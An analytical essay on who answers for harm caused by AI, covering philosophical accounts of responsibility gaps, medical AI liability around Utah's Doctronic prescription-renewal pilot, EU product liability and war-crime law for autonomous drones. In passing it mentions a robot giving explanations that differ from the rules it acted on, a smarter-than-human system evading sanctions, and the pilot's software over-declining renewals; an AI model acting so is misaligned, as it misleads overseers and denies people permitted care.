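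Champagne and Tonkens could reply that the law sometimes convicts people without proof of fault. Kiener points out that such offenses are usually minor and carry little stigma, and that the burden normally falls on those who profit most from a dangerous activity. But killing prisoners is one of the worst crimes, and the commander isn't the main beneficiary of the war. Letting her decide case by case whether to accept liability would be fairer, but if she refused, nobody would be liable and the responsibility gap would remain open.

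The same argument applies to Taddeo and Blanchard's view. An officer who gambles recklessly with a weapon is to blame even if she never accepted responsibility. If she instead takes a reasonable risk and is unlucky, she has no fault to accept, and a court that punishes her anyway makes her a scapegoat, even though she agreed to become one. Walzer's objection to hanging General Yamashita as an example to other commanders would still hold if Yamashita had agreed to take the blame.

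However, the general can promise, for example, to resign after a massacre, face the relatives and open the army's files to investigators. If she then refuses, we can blame her for breaking her word. Such a promise is useful, and it doesn't require anyone to pretend that she committed the massacre.

### Volunteering to answer

Kiener's own proposal is close to this. He thinks people can make themselves answerable for harm that an AI system causes, even after the harm has happened. They then owe the victims an explanation, and often an apology and some effort to prevent it from happening again.

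Kiener starts from the philosopher David Owens's view that promises matter partly because they give authority to the person who receives them. If a friend promises to help me move house, I can hold her to it or let her off. Kiener argues that people who have been harmed want a similar authority. They want an explanation, but they also want someone to owe them one, so that they can demand it or decide that they have heard enough. If no one owes them an explanation, the harm is treated like damage to an object, a matter for the insurance company.

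Kiener thinks only someone who took part in developing or using the system can take on this kind of responsibility. A stranger who claimed responsibility for a drone strike would have nothing to explain, and the victims' relatives might find the claim insulting. Champagne and Tonkens would accept a minister whose only connection to the strike is her signature, but Kiener's requirement excludes her.

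Participants can refuse, so the gap may stay open. Kiener thinks refusing is sometimes wrong, particularly when the harm is severe and nobody else can respond meaningfully. He would also let armies and other employers make answerability a condition of certain posts. This is fairer than the blank check because an innocent officer would have to explain herself but would not face punishment.

If the victims' need for an explanation already obliged whoever could provide it, nobody would have to volunteer. But Kiener argues that wanting someone to have a duty doesn't create the duty. My neighbor may badly want me to be obliged to paint his house, but I am not. Kiener adds that a speaker who isn't already responsible can express regret but can't really apologize.

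The reply works for the neighbor, who has no claim on me. But the commander put the victims in danger by releasing the weapon, and Himmelreich argues that she is answerable for taking that risk. His argument doesn't depend on anything she says afterward. If he is right, volunteering can clarify her duty but doesn't create it. Kiener's later work moves toward a similar view.

### Too many people to ask

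In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener argues that AI leaves us with too many responsible people, not too few. He thinks a person is answerable for a harm if both of these conditions hold:

1. The person caused the harm or contributed to it.
2. The person had a duty to guard against harm of that kind.

Kiener calls this "strict moral answerability" because it doesn't require any fault. The careful lorry driver who runs over a child satisfies both conditions.

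Kiener borrows an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner to explain why even a careful person should have to answer for harm. If I have a reason to take my children to the beach today and don't do it, that reason remains as a reason to do the next best thing, such as going tomorrow or at least apologizing. The lorry driver took every precaution to keep pedestrians safe, but the precautions failed. Kiener thinks the next best thing is to answer to the parents, and that a driver who dismissed the death as bad luck would show contempt for the child.

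AI systems have many more contributors. In one of Kiener's examples, an engineer named Carol writes software that makes a self-driving car speed up when the road looks clear, but the software occasionally mistakes a short break in fog for a clear road. The car's owner, Dan, fits tires that save fuel but grip poorly on wet roads. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tires would have caused the crash alone. Kiener holds Carol and Dan each answerable for the whole crash, because a person's responsibility doesn't shrink when more people contribute. The people who tested the car, designed its warnings or approved it for the road may be answerable too. But someone who designed a faulty backup system that never switched on isn't answerable, because that system didn't contribute to the crash.

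If we apply these conditions to a drone that bombs surrendering soldiers, the commander, the engineers who trained the drone and the officials who bought it are all answerable, because they contributed to the attack and had a duty to guard against unlawful killing. Kiener therefore sees no gap in answerability. He sees a dilemma, because we can't practically demand answers from so many people, but picking out a few treats them arbitrarily and unjustly.

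Neither half of the dilemma is as serious as Kiener suggests. Plane crash investigators already question designers, mechanics, pilots and controllers, and can do so without putting any of them on trial. Kiener concedes that contributing more to a harm can give someone a stronger duty to answer and make it appropriate to ask that person first. So it isn't arbitrary to begin with the commander who decided when and where to launch the drone.

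A volunteer can still be useful where several people have equally strong duties. Kiener suggests that someone who comes forward gives the others permission to single her out, so they do her no injustice. This also helps explain how a declaration could make someone responsible, since she was already answerable and the declaration only settles who will speak first.

The bigger problem is that an answer may contain very little. Kiener thinks it may be enough for a blameless driver to say that he did his best and that the failure was beyond his control. A widow could hear this from two hundred engineers and still not know why the drone killed her husband. An institution has to put together what each engineer knows, and an army can assign that job before it uses the weapon.

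Kiener also asks people who believe in responsibility gaps why they would still need blame once everyone has given proper answers. He accepts that blame can follow if the answers reveal a fault, but doesn't think we should look for someone to blame when they don't. Anyone who believes a gap remains has to explain what the victims would still be missing. Some victims may want somebody to suffer for the harm, but they have no claim to that if nobody did anything wrong.

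### Sharing responsibility for a misdiagnosis

In medicine, Lang and colleagues want the people involved to divide the missing responsibility among themselves, drawing on Kiener's idea that people can take responsibility by declaring it. Clinicians and hospitals would take responsibility for the explanatory gap and the retrospective accountability gap, and programmers and their companies for the anticipatory and corrective ones. The table applies this division to the radiologist who deferred to a program and didn't recommend a biopsy, and whose patient then died.

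| Gap | Who accepts it | What they would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipatory | Programmers and their company | Look for the kinds of patients and images on which the program fails, and warn hospitals before it harms someone |
| Explanatory | Radiologist and hospital | Tell the family that the radiologist suspected cancer, why he followed the program, and how often it is wrong |
| Retrospective accountability | Radiologist and hospital | Apologize, and help with the family's losses even if the hospital doesn't consider the error malpractice |
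| Corrective | Programmers and their company | Study the missed tumor and adjust the program so that similar errors become less likely |

Lang and colleagues assign the gaps according to who is closest to the problem and what habits they want each group to have. Programmers who ignore their products' errors may become careless about the people those products affect. Clinicians who never have to face a family may start approving whatever the program recommends. They suggest the radiologist could say that he relied on technology that rarely makes mistakes and had hoped to spare the patient an invasive procedure, and then add, "I am sorry to have failed in that charge."

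A lawyer would probably tell a radiologist to express sympathy without apologizing, since an apology might invite a lawsuit. Lang and colleagues reply that doctors who use a better program make fewer errors and so should face less liability overall. This may be true on average, but a radiologist's apology could still be used against him in court.

Lang and colleagues describe taking responsibility as "forced supererogation," a term from the philosopher Shlomo Cohen. An act is supererogatory if it goes beyond a person's duty, like running into a burning house to save a stranger. Usually people can decline without doing anything wrong. Cohen thinks there are situations without this option, in which acting is especially praiseworthy and refusing is wrong but not blameworthy. Lang and colleagues place the radiologist, the hospital and the company in this situation. None of them is to blame for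 the death, but they all chose to make or use a program that they knew would sometimes make errors no one could explain.

This description is too generous to someone who refuses. A hospital that won't speak to the dead patient's family deserves blame, and so does a company that learns of a fatal error and doesn't study it. Most of the tasks in the table, including the doctor's explanation and apology, are duties that come with the job whether or not anyone volunteers. The clearest exception is the hospital's offer to help with losses when it has done nothing wrong, which may go beyond what it owes.

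The division of tasks is still valuable, because otherwise the family would have to find out whether to complain to the doctor, the hospital or the company. But declaring responsibility doesn't reveal how the program works, so a radiologist who accepts the duty to explain the diagnosis may still be unable to say why the program classified the tumor as benign. Nobody can fill the anticipatory gap after the patient has died, so the company has to accept that task before it sells the program. If it doesn't, the hospital should refuse to buy the program.

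Lang and colleagues suggest that their scheme might also suit armies, which have clear organizational structures too. An army's contractors could agree to study every wrongful attack, and its officers could agree to explain each one to the victims' relatives. These relatives would have more trouble enforcing the agreements than a patient's family would, since they may live in enemy territory and the army may classify the files.

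### Sparrow on punishing machines

Sparrow argues that we cannot place the blame on the machine, even if no person can fairly take it. In his view, being morally responsible means being an appropriate target of blame or praise, and therefore of punishment or reward. Champagne quotes him in *The Mandatory Ontology of Robot Responsibility* as saying that the target of punishment "must be capable of suffering."

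For a machine to be punished, Sparrow requires that its suffering be morally compelling, meaning that it matters to us in the way that a person's suffering does. He doubts that machines will ever suffer in this way. Engineers could build a robot with an internal score that falls whenever it attacks the wrong people, and that makes it avoid such attacks in the future. But lowering the score, like turning down a furnace's thermostat, would change the machine's behavior without punishing it.

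If robots could suffer enough to be punished, armies would have less reason to want them. One of the main attractions of a combat robot is that nobody mourns when the enemy destroys it. A robot that could suffer would have interests of its own, and sending it into battle would raise many of the same moral questions as sending a soldier.

Sparrow's argument ties responsibility closely to punishment. A murderer who dies before his trial can't be punished, but he was still responsible for the murder. Sparrow can reply that the murderer was at least the kind of being that could be punished, but he still has to explain why answerability requires the ability to suffer. Owing someone reasons seems to depend on having reasons and understanding why the other person wants them. Today's combat drones fall far short of that condition too, so Sparrow's conclusion about them may be right even if his reason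 for it is wrong.

### Tigard on holding machines responsible

In *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, Tigard argues that we can hold something responsible in several ways, and that some of them can suitably be applied to machines. He builds on a tradition that began with Strawson. If someone treads on my hand, it may hurt just as much whether or not they meant to, but I resent it only if it shows contempt or indifference toward me. Strawson thought that feelings like resentment and gratitude are at the core of how we hold people responsible. He contrasted them with an "objective" attitude, in which we see someone as a problem to manage or a patient to treat.

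Gary Watson later argued that this practice has two sides. When we call an act cowardly, we attribute it to the person's character. When we hold the person accountable for it, we also make a demand and may impose a penalty. Shoemaker added a third kind of responsibility, answerability, which concerns a person's judgment. On his account, someone can be responsible in one way but not in another, which he thinks may be true of some people with mental disorders. A young child can likewise be spiteful without being a fit subject for a trial.

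Tigard extends this thinking to machines, while admitting that he departs from Shoemaker, who wrote about people. He doesn't think machines can bear the full responsibility of an adult human. But we can correct a system that makes mistakes, restrict what it does or sanction it in some other way, and a system that learns may then behave better. He notes that we fine companies even though a company can't feel remorse. In a follow-up article, he denies that technology has created a responsibility gap. He sees moral responsibility as a flexible process made up of several practices, which people can adapt to new kinds of machines.

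This is a sensible account of what to do with a faulty machine, but it is less clear that correcting a machine holds it responsible. When engineers retrain a program or take it out of service, they treat it as a problem to manage, which is the attitude Strawson contrasted with holding someone responsible. A fine works on a company because its owners lose money and its managers may lose their jobs. Fining a robot would only take money from its owner or insurer.

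In *Artificial Agents in Natural Moral Communities*, a short reply to Champagne, Tigard (2021) cites a 2016 case in which a mother said that a security robot had injured her toddler at a shopping center in Stanford, California. She might well be angry with the robot, and the operator could reprogram it or take it off patrol. But if the operator told her that it had held the robot responsible and considered the matter closed, she would still want to know who had let the robot patrol among small children and whether anyone had tested it there. Sanctioning the robot answers neither question, so it can't replace the responsibility of the people who deployed the robot.

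Tigard also recognizes that sanctions are less likely to work on a system that has become more intelligent than humans, because it might find ways around them. If sanctions only make sense as a means of control, they fail in the case where we would most want someone to be responsible.

### Being responsible and being held responsible

Champagne objects that Tigard has the order wrong, since we normally hold people responsible because we think they are responsible. He asks us to imagine that police in China arrest a tourist for spying and demand to know where a secret briefcase is. The tourist truthfully says he doesn't know, but a spy would say the same. Even if state television broadcasts the story and a billion people blame him, he is still innocent and still doesn't know where the briefcase is. Champagne thinks blaming a robot is the same mistake, because the robot lacks the mental states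 that would make it guilty.

Tigard replies that hardly anyone holds either view in its extreme form. He also cites Champagne's remark that a person is guilty once a jury has found him guilty. Taken literally, this means that the verdict makes him guilty, which is closer to Tigard's position. But Champagne was assuming that the jury had investigated properly and got the facts right, so the remark doesn't help Tigard much.

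Another of Champagne's examples supports Tigard's view better. A woman in Quebec worked as a nurse for twenty years without qualifications, until an official noticed that the age indicated by her license number didn't match her own. Nobody had evidence that she was bad at the job, but people still thought it mattered that she wasn't a real nurse. Champagne concludes that we care about what things really are. But a real nurse is someone the proper authority has licensed, so in her case a social practice does create the fact.

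The two examples fit different kinds of responsibility. People can create offices, attach duties to them, and decide who must answer to a grieving family, but they can't decide what somebody knew or did. An agreement can therefore make a general answerable for a massacre without making her guilty of it, just as a billion people can't make the tourist a spy by blaming him. This counts against Champagne's proposal with Tonkens, which also tries to create blame by agreement. Champagne still defends it because a human who switched on a violent robot must have something to lose, but that is a reason to make the general answerable, and her signature still doesn't make her a murderer.

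We might still give a machine a duty to answer, even if we can't blame it. Some robots can already report why they did something. But Champagne cites roboticists who found that the parts of a system that produce the most trusted explanations aren't necessarily the ones that best help it perform its task. A robot could describe rules different from the ones it acted on. If a hospital let its diagnostic program write to the family of a patient it had misdiagnosed, the letter might be clear and considerate but give the wrong reason for the error. Someone at the hospital would have to check the explanation before sending it, and the family could hold that person to it.

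## Who is legally answerable when medical AI harms a patient?

A patient harmed by medical AI may need money for her care. New Zealand would pay her from a public fund, but in the United States she usually has to sue the clinician, the hospital or the company that made the software. These lawsuits fall under rules that courts developed for human doctors and physical products.

### What the patient has to prove

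In a malpractice claim, the patient must prove that the clinician owed her a duty of care, fell below the standard of care and injured her as a result. She normally needs another doctor to testify about that standard. If her doctor followed a program's advice, the experts will argue about whether a competent doctor would have followed it too. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) suggests that the standard of care may come to include AI, in which case a doctor could be negligent for ignoring a good program.

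A hospital can be vicariously liable for its employees' negligence at work. It can also be negligent itself, for example if it bought a program without checking how well it worked on patients like its own. To prove that, the patient needs evidence from the hospital's files about how it chose and monitored the program.

Product liability makes a company pay for injuries caused by a defect in its product. A patient harmed by software would usually argue that its design was unsafe or its warnings were inadequate. In many states she has to describe a reasonable alternative design that would have prevented her injury. The company may reply that software is a service rather than a product, and American courts have disagreed about this. It may also say that it warned her doctor, since makers of prescription drugs and medical devices generally have to warn doctors rather than patients.

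Opaque software makes a patient's case harder to prove. According to Medical Brief, Harvard law professor Glenn Cohen expects patients to have trouble finding out how a program works, proposing a better design and showing that the program caused the harm. Suppose a neural network misses a tumor. To show that a better design would have caught it, the patient might have to pay an expert to build a second network and run it on her scan. She would then have to show that earlier treatment would have helped her. Cohen adds that the defendants may blame one another, or may have already agreed by contract who will pay.

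In an Alabama wrongful death case that Bettelheim mentions, the developer of a screening tool for heart abnormalities escaped liability because its license agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. Decision-support software by definition leaves the final decision to a doctor, so its makers will have an easy defense if other courts reason the same way. Developers can't use this defense when no doctor makes the decision, and Utah is testing software that may eventually work that way.

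### Doctronic's pilot in Utah

In January 2026 Utah agreed to a twelve-month pilot in which software from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. A patient pays $4 per renewal, according to Medical Economics (2026). The software checks which drugs pharmacies have dispensed to the patient, asks about side effects and allergies, and decides whether to renew the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days. It handles about 190 common drugs for long-term conditions. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance, and it must refer complicated cases to a physician.

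State and federal laws technically don't let AI programs handle prescriptions. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Utah officials waived the requirements and that the federal Food and Drug Administration signaled it would not intervene. Under the state's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), injured patients keep every legal remedy against the company, so compensation is left to the courts. Doctronic must also cover any claims against the state agencies that arise from its work. Only the state's licensing division gives up some of its powers, which suspends part of professional discipline.

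Mark Steinagel and Zach Boyd, the officials who run the licensing division and the AI office, described three phases in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026):

1. A licensed physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. The software sends renewals itself, and a clinician reviews them soon afterward.
3. Clinicians check only a random sample.

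Published accounts differ on the details. Healthesystems describes the first phase as the first 250 patients and the second as the next 1,000, with a review of every renewal. Medical Economics gives the threshold as 250 renewals in each class of drug. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check only 10 percent of cases in phase two. If so, most patients would lose physician review one phase earlier than the state's letter implies.

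The letter was a reply to the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state and had learned of the pilot only after it began. In April, eleven of the board's fourteen members asked the state to suspend the pilot. Steinagel and Boyd refused the next day, because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. The pilot was still in phase one in August.

By then Doctronic had published results for the first five months, based on reviews by its own physicians. The software recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the first physician to review a recommendation agreed 91 percent of the time. After a second physician reviewed the disputed cases, at least one of the two had found 97 percent of the recommendations appropriate. Out of 1,000 requests, the software would approve 720, and neither physician would endorse about 22 of those. The software declined to approve the remaining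 28 percent of requests, and physicians thought it had been too cautious in 31 percent of those cases. After about three months, the state's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, listed no serious safety incidents, but the state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. Outside testers had found ways someone might trick the system.

Doctronic says it has a first-of-its-kind malpractice policy for AI, according to Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026). *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*, an article by lawyers on JD Supra, describes the policy as covering the AI's decisions. But malpractice insurance pays only if the insured company is liable, and Doctronic's terms of service stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice." The terms also denied any doctor–patient relationship between Doctronic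 and its patients, and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Renewals cost $4 each, so a patient would have to buy more than 50 in six months to raise the limit above $200.

In its *Policy Memorandum* (May 6, 2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed deleting the malpractice waiver and lifting the limit on damages for renewals in the pilot. American courts often refuse to enforce such waivers in medical care, but reading one may still discourage a patient from calling a lawyer.

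### A renewal that goes wrong

Suppose the pilot has reached phase three. A 70-year-old woman takes apixaban, a blood thinner on Doctronic's list. A hospital treats her for a bleeding ulcer and tells her to stop taking it, but she goes home with changes to six of her medicines and overlooks that one. Her pharmacy records still show an active prescription. The Office's memorandum describes this weakness in dispensing data, which may still list a drug when a hospital's discharge summary shows that a doctor stopped it. A few weeks later she asks for a renewal. The software asks whether apixaban is giving her any trouble, she says no, and it orders another 90 days' supply. She has a bleed in the brain and needs nursing care for the rest of her life.

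Her claims depend on which phase the pilot is in.

| Claim | Phase one | Phase three |
|---|---|---|
| Malpractice by a physician | She can sue the physician who approved the renewal | No physician saw her request |
| Vicarious liability | Doctronic may have to pay for its physician's negligence | There may be no negligent employee |
| Doctronic's own negligence | She can challenge its choice of drugs and questions | She can also challenge the decision to remove physician review |
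| Product liability | Doctronic can point to the physician | Doctronic has to defend the software's decision as its own |

Even in phase one, she would have difficulty proving malpractice. Her expert would testify that a competent doctor asks about recent bleeding before renewing a blood thinner. Doctronic's expert could answer that clinics often approve renewals from a queue, with little attention to each patient. The Office describes this practice and notes that pharmacists in most states can issue emergency refills from dispensing records alone. Following common practice doesn't always meet the standard of care, but it helps the defense.

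The physician would also have worked from the same pharmacy records and answers as the software. If he had approved the renewal, Doctronic's figures would have counted it as an agreement. The reported agreement rates therefore can't show how often both miss a danger recorded elsewhere. The American College of Physicians (ACP) told the board that agreement rates alone do not establish that the tool is safe to use independently.

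In phase three, an injured patient might try to sue Doctronic for malpractice as if the company were a doctor. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace that courts haven't worked out whether a company in Doctronic's position has a doctor's responsibility, mostly because no one has brought them the question. The Office thinks Doctronic is in effect exercising the clinical judgment that exposes doctors to malpractice claims. In *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, the law firm Dinsmore raises the related concern that the system may be practicing medicine. The Office's view is better, because otherwise a company could escape malpractice law by removing the doctor.

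Treating the company like a doctor would also reduce the problem of the software's opacity. The standard of care concerns what a doctor did, so nobody has to explain what happened in the doctor's brain. If the software had a record of the patient's ulcer and renewed the drug anyway, she could prove that the renewal was unreasonable without knowing how the software worked.

She would have fairly strong claims that the company itself was negligent and that its product was defectively designed. The Office's memorandum proposed that the software ask about unusual bruising, signs of bleeding and recent or planned procedures before each renewal of apixaban, and refer the patient to a physician if any answer was yes. It also proposed limiting the first renewal to 30 days and requiring a physician visit at about day 90. If Doctronic had received these proposals and left the questions out, her lawyer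 could use the memorandum to show that the company knew of the danger and that a safer design existed. Her case would be much easier to prove than one over a missed tumor, because jurors wouldn't need to understand a neural network to see that a question was missing.

Doctronic would reply that the hospital had told her to stop the drug. The jury might reduce her award because she overlooked the instruction, or assign part of the fault to the hospital for explaining it badly. Courts are used to settling such disputes, but she may need the money long before the case is decided.

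The pilots are also moving beyond renewals. In October 2026 Utah added three more, including one in which AI issues first prescriptions for acne, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). A doctor had originally chosen apixaban for the woman, but a first prescription may not rest on any earlier doctor's decision, so the case for treating the company that runs the software as the prescriber is even stronger.

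### How contracts move the cost

Doctronic both makes its software and provides the service, but a hospital usually buys its software from another company. Their contract may contain an indemnity clause, in which one party promises to cover the other's losses. Suppose a jury awards a patient $2 million and assigns 70 percent of the fault to the developer and 30 percent to the hospital. If the hospital has promised to indemnify the developer, it has to reimburse the developer's $1.4 million share and so pays the full $2 million. Litton had no such promise from Ford after the death of Robert Williams, but a developer today can ask for one before selling its software.

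The clause doesn't reduce the patient's award, since she never signed the contract. But it takes away much of the developer's financial reason to make the program safer, and it makes the hospital pay for harm from a program it may be unable to inspect or change. A hospital with good lawyers can negotiate the developer's terms, but a small rural clinic probably has to accept them or go without the program.

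Brian Anderson, who runs the Coalition for Health AI, described a "standoff" between hospitals and the leading AI developers over who will control AI agents and be responsible for them (Tanner, 2026, *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*). He said that in most states, health care providers are liable if something goes wrong while they use an AI tool. Hospitals are especially afraid that an agent might act outside their protected systems and expose patients' private records. Anderson sees Doctronic's malpractice insurance as a sign that technology companies may come to accept a share of the liability, but that may be too hopeful given what Doctronic wrote in its terms of service.

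Each side in the standoff has a point. The developer knows how it built and tested the agent, while the hospital decides which records the agent can open and which patients it deals with. The developer should pay if a design flaw in the agent exposes private records, and the hospital should pay if it gave a scheduling agent access to every patient's psychiatric notes. Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers to monitor their systems' performance, while the device makers' trade group opposes monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of a product's risk.

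### The American Medical Association's proposals

In late October 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest physicians' group in the United States, published a framework for dividing liability differently, with separate responsibilities for physicians, developers and the organizations that deploy AI. Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that the AMA argues physicians shouldn't have to stand between AI and patients when much of what matters is outside their control. The AMA also opposes indemnity clauses that favor vendors, according to Bruce (2026) in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*.

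In November the AMA asked for laws that would protect physicians who use AI tools as intended and make AI companies carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. It also wants any hospital, insurer or vendor that requires physicians to use a particular product to be responsible for that product's harmful errors. Nashville Medical News reported that earlier AMA principles assigned all liability to whoever mandates a tool and required developers of autonomous clinical AI to accept liability for its failures. Under those principles, Doctronic would have to pay for the woman's brain injury in phase three.

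The AMA is right not to blame physicians who have no way to check a program. In one of its examples, a program makes a plausible recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and the physician can't verify what information it used. Blaming her would repeat the mistake of blaming whoever approved a decision last. Jesse Ehrenfeld of the AMA told Law360 that the Federation of State Medical Boards' principles would make the physician solely liable, whereas the AMA wants liability to be shared.

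The proposal's weakness is that malpractice law already protects a physician who uses a program as its maker intended and meets the standard of care. A legal shield would mainly help a physician who used the program as intended but was careless in some other way, perhaps by ignoring a symptom that contradicted its advice. The AMA can reply that innocent physicians still have to pay for lawyers and face juries, and experiments with mock jurors give physicians some reason to worry. These concerns support a quick way to dismiss weak claims, but not immunity for negligent physicians.

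A liability shield could also leave patients with no one to sue. For example, a program might recommend a drug based on an old diagnosis. The doctor accepts the recommendation without opening the patient's chart, and the patient loses $1 million in earnings and medical costs. A jury would assign 40 percent of the fault to the doctor and 60 percent to the developer. The new law protects the doctor because she used the program as intended. The developer, like the one in Alabama, points to a license that leaves final decisions to doctors. If the hospital did nothing wrong and has no duty to pay for a protected doctor, the patient gets nothing.

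Compulsory insurance would not solve this, since an insurer pays only when the developer is liable. Lawmakers who protect the doctor should therefore make the developer liable for the doctor's share, whatever the developer's license says. They would also need to define "as intended" themselves, because a developer that wrote the definition could tell doctors to verify every result and then treat any doctor who relied on the program as having misused it.

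The proposal does not fit easily with another position the AMA took in November, which distinguishes AI as a tool that supports health care from the practice of medicine. The two positions are consistent for decision support, because a physician can answer for how she uses the software while its maker answers for defects in it. In phase three of the Utah pilot, though, no physician uses the tool, so it is hard to say who is practicing medicine if the software isn't.

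### Liability in the European Union

The European Union has strengthened patients' claims against manufacturers. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, is due to apply from December 9, 2026, through laws that each member state has to pass. It covers products that reach the market after that date, while the 1985 directive still governs earlier ones. The new directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A patient has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her injury, but not that anyone was careless.

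The directive also makes it easier for patients to prove claims about opaque programs. Once a patient has presented a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the patient may only have to show that a defect or its causal role is likely. The court then presumes the defect or causal role unless the company proves otherwise, which gives the company a reason to explain how its program works.

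If the woman with the ulcer lived in Spain and used a similar service released after December 9, the company couldn't enforce a $200 limit on its liability, because the directive forbids such limits in contracts. The company might argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. Member states can restrict this defense, and it would fail here because the danger of giving blood thinners to someone with a bleeding ulcer is well known. The company might also argue that it provides medical care, which is a service rather than a product, but that would invite a malpractice claim under national law.

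The directive does little for a patient whose doctor or hospital misused a sound program. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people bring claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally withdrew it later that year. Claims based on fault therefore still depend on national law, and a patient may find it easier to sue the maker of a program than the hospital that used it badly.

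### What a lawsuit gives the patient

If Doctronic's insurer paid the woman, she could afford her nursing care. She might also get an explanation, depending on how the case ended. Before a trial, her lawyers could demand the log of her conversation with the software and the company's internal messages about apixaban, and they could question under oath the people who chose the drugs. She might learn far more than a grieving family learns from a radiologist who knows only how often his program is wrong. But most lawsuits end in a settlement, often with a promise of secrecy, and a company can offer more money to keep its reasons private.

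Utah's agreement makes Doctronic partly answerable without a lawsuit. The company must tell patients its name and contact details, that they are dealing with AI, and how to complain to the state. It must also tell the state about complaints and any harm from a renewal that it learns of. The woman would at least know whom to ask. The state could also require the company to give her a written account of what its software asked, which records it used, and why the company allowed it to renew apixaban.

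Paying compensation does not settle who is morally to blame. A jury can find a company negligent without deciding which of its employees was at fault. A manager who knew about the danger and excluded the questions about bleeding from the software to get more renewals approved would be seriously to blame, yet the company and its insurer would probably pay the whole award. A medical board can revoke the license of a doctor who does this, but the manager may not have one. The state can cancel the pilot program, which would protect other patients but might leave the manager free to do the same thing at another company.

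## Who is legally answerable when an autonomous weapon kills unlawfully?

A patient injured by medical software can at least try to sue its maker. The families of people killed by an autonomous weapon have fewer options, because the law of war relies mostly on prosecuting individuals and on claims between states.

Suppose a colonel launches an autonomous drone to patrol a road for two hours and destroy any military trucks it finds. The drone classifies a civilian bus as a military truck and fires, killing fourteen passengers. Prosecutors could try to charge somebody with a war crime. They could also invoke command responsibility, which makes a superior criminally responsible for subordinates' crimes that the superior failed to prevent or punish. Or the passengers' government could hold the colonel's country responsible.

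### Mistakes and war crimes

The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to attack civilians intentionally. Article 30 requires intent and knowledge for most crimes in the treaty. A person intends a result if she means to cause it or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events."

The colonel meant to destroy trucks and didn't know the drone would attack a bus. Her mistake excuses her, as it would excuse a pilot who honestly mistook the bus for a truck. The engineers who trained the drone have the same defense, unless one of them deliberately taught it to attack buses. The court tries only human beings, and today's drones have no intentions that could make them guilty.

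People have made similar mistakes without autonomous weapons. In May 1999 American bombers destroyed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, because intelligence officers had wrongly identified the building as a Yugoslav military agency. A committee advising the prosecutor of the United Nations war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia recommended against an investigation. It reasoned that the aircrew were not responsible for being given the wrong target, and that senior leaders had relied on wrong information from another agency.

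### When launching the drone is a crime

The colonel's legal position changes if she knew the drone's error rate. Suppose tests showed that it misclassifies 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles as military trucks, that its errors are independent, and that it attacks everything it classifies as a truck. The risk that it will attack a civilian vehicle then depends on how many of them use the road.

| Civilian vehicles the drone examines | Expected attacks on civilian vehicles | Chance of at least one |
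|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.02 | 2 percent |
| 400 | 0.4 | 33 percent |
| 5,000 | 5 | more than 99 percent |

If the colonel has read the test results and sends the drone over a highway with 5,000 civilian vehicles, she knows it will almost certainly attack some of them. The Rome Statute makes it a crime to launch an attack knowing that it will cause civilian harm clearly excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. Destroying five civilian vehicles to hit one or two trucks would probably qualify. But that crime applies only in wars between states. In a civil war, the prosecutor would have to argue that the colonel had directed an attack against civilians, and she would answer that she was targeting trucks.

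Sending the drone to the road with 400 vehicles is reckless, but the colonel may well escape conviction at the International Criminal Court, because its judges have generally read Article 30 as requiring the accused to be close to certain that the harm would occur. The Yugoslavia tribunal held that recklessness was enough for the crime of attacking civilians when it tried Stanislav Galić, a general who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. A national court that followed this ruling could convict the colonel, and her own army could discipline her for carelessness even if no court convicted her.

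Article 30 also gives commanders an incentive to avoid learning about a weapon's risks. If the colonel never asked for the test results, a prosecutor will find it harder to prove that she knew civilians would die, so she has a better defense than an officer who read the results, even though she behaved worse.

### Why the drone is not a subordinate

Command responsibility looks more promising, because a military commander can be guilty of failing to learn what her forces were doing. Under Article 28, a prosecutor has to prove four things:

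1. Forces under the commander's effective control committed a crime that the Statute covers.
2. The commander knew, or should have known in the circumstances, that they were committing it or were about to.
3. The commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or stop the crime, or to report it for investigation and prosecution.
4. The crime resulted from the commander's failure to control those forces properly.

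The case against the colonel fails at the first step because the drone can't commit a crime, so there is no crime for her to prevent or punish. This holds even if she controls the drone more tightly than she could control any soldier.

But if a sergeant had been watching the drone's camera, recognized the bus and deliberately let the attack go ahead, he would be guilty of a war crime. If the colonel had received but not read reports that he had done this before, a court could find that she should have known and convict her as well.

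If there were no sergeant, and the unread reports described two earlier attacks by the drone on buses, the colonel would be just as careless. But Article 28 would no longer apply, and the prosecutor would have to prove intent and knowledge under Article 30. Replacing a soldier with a machine therefore makes a careless commander harder to convict. Legislators could correct this without treating drones as soldiers, by making it a crime to launch an autonomous weapon with reckless disregard for civilians.

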